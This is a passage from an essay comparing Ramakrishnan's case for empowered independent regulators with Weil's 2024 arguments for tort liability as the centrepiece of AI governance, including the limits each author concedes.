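A regulator can require tests before anyone is hurt, including tests for dangers that could bankrupt the developer. It can also send independent experts to look for risks that the company would prefer not to find. Ramakrishnan therefore concludes that no change to liability is enough, and that independent bodies need legal power to check whether developers are investigating and reducing their risks. In 2024 he had argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, but he now writes that they are emerging.

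In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that liability should do more than fill gaps until regulation arrives. He argues elsewhere that regulators know less than developers do and that legislators cannot agree on how dangerous AI is. Liability does not require that agreement, because a developer that thinks its model is safe can release it and pay only if it is wrong. Liability also gives developers a continuing reason to improve safety, whereas a company that has won regulatory approval may see little reason to do more.

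Liability works only if the company can pay for its mistake and victims can prove their case. Weil accepts that requiring approval before release may be necessary if near misses turn out to be rare. In *The Limits of Liability*, Weil (2024) also concedes that liability would do little to restrain governments, which the law often shields from lawsuits and which respond more to political pressure than to financial loss.

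Ramakrishnan, for his part, would keep negligence even under strong regulation, because companies may influence their regulators and employ most of the leading experts.
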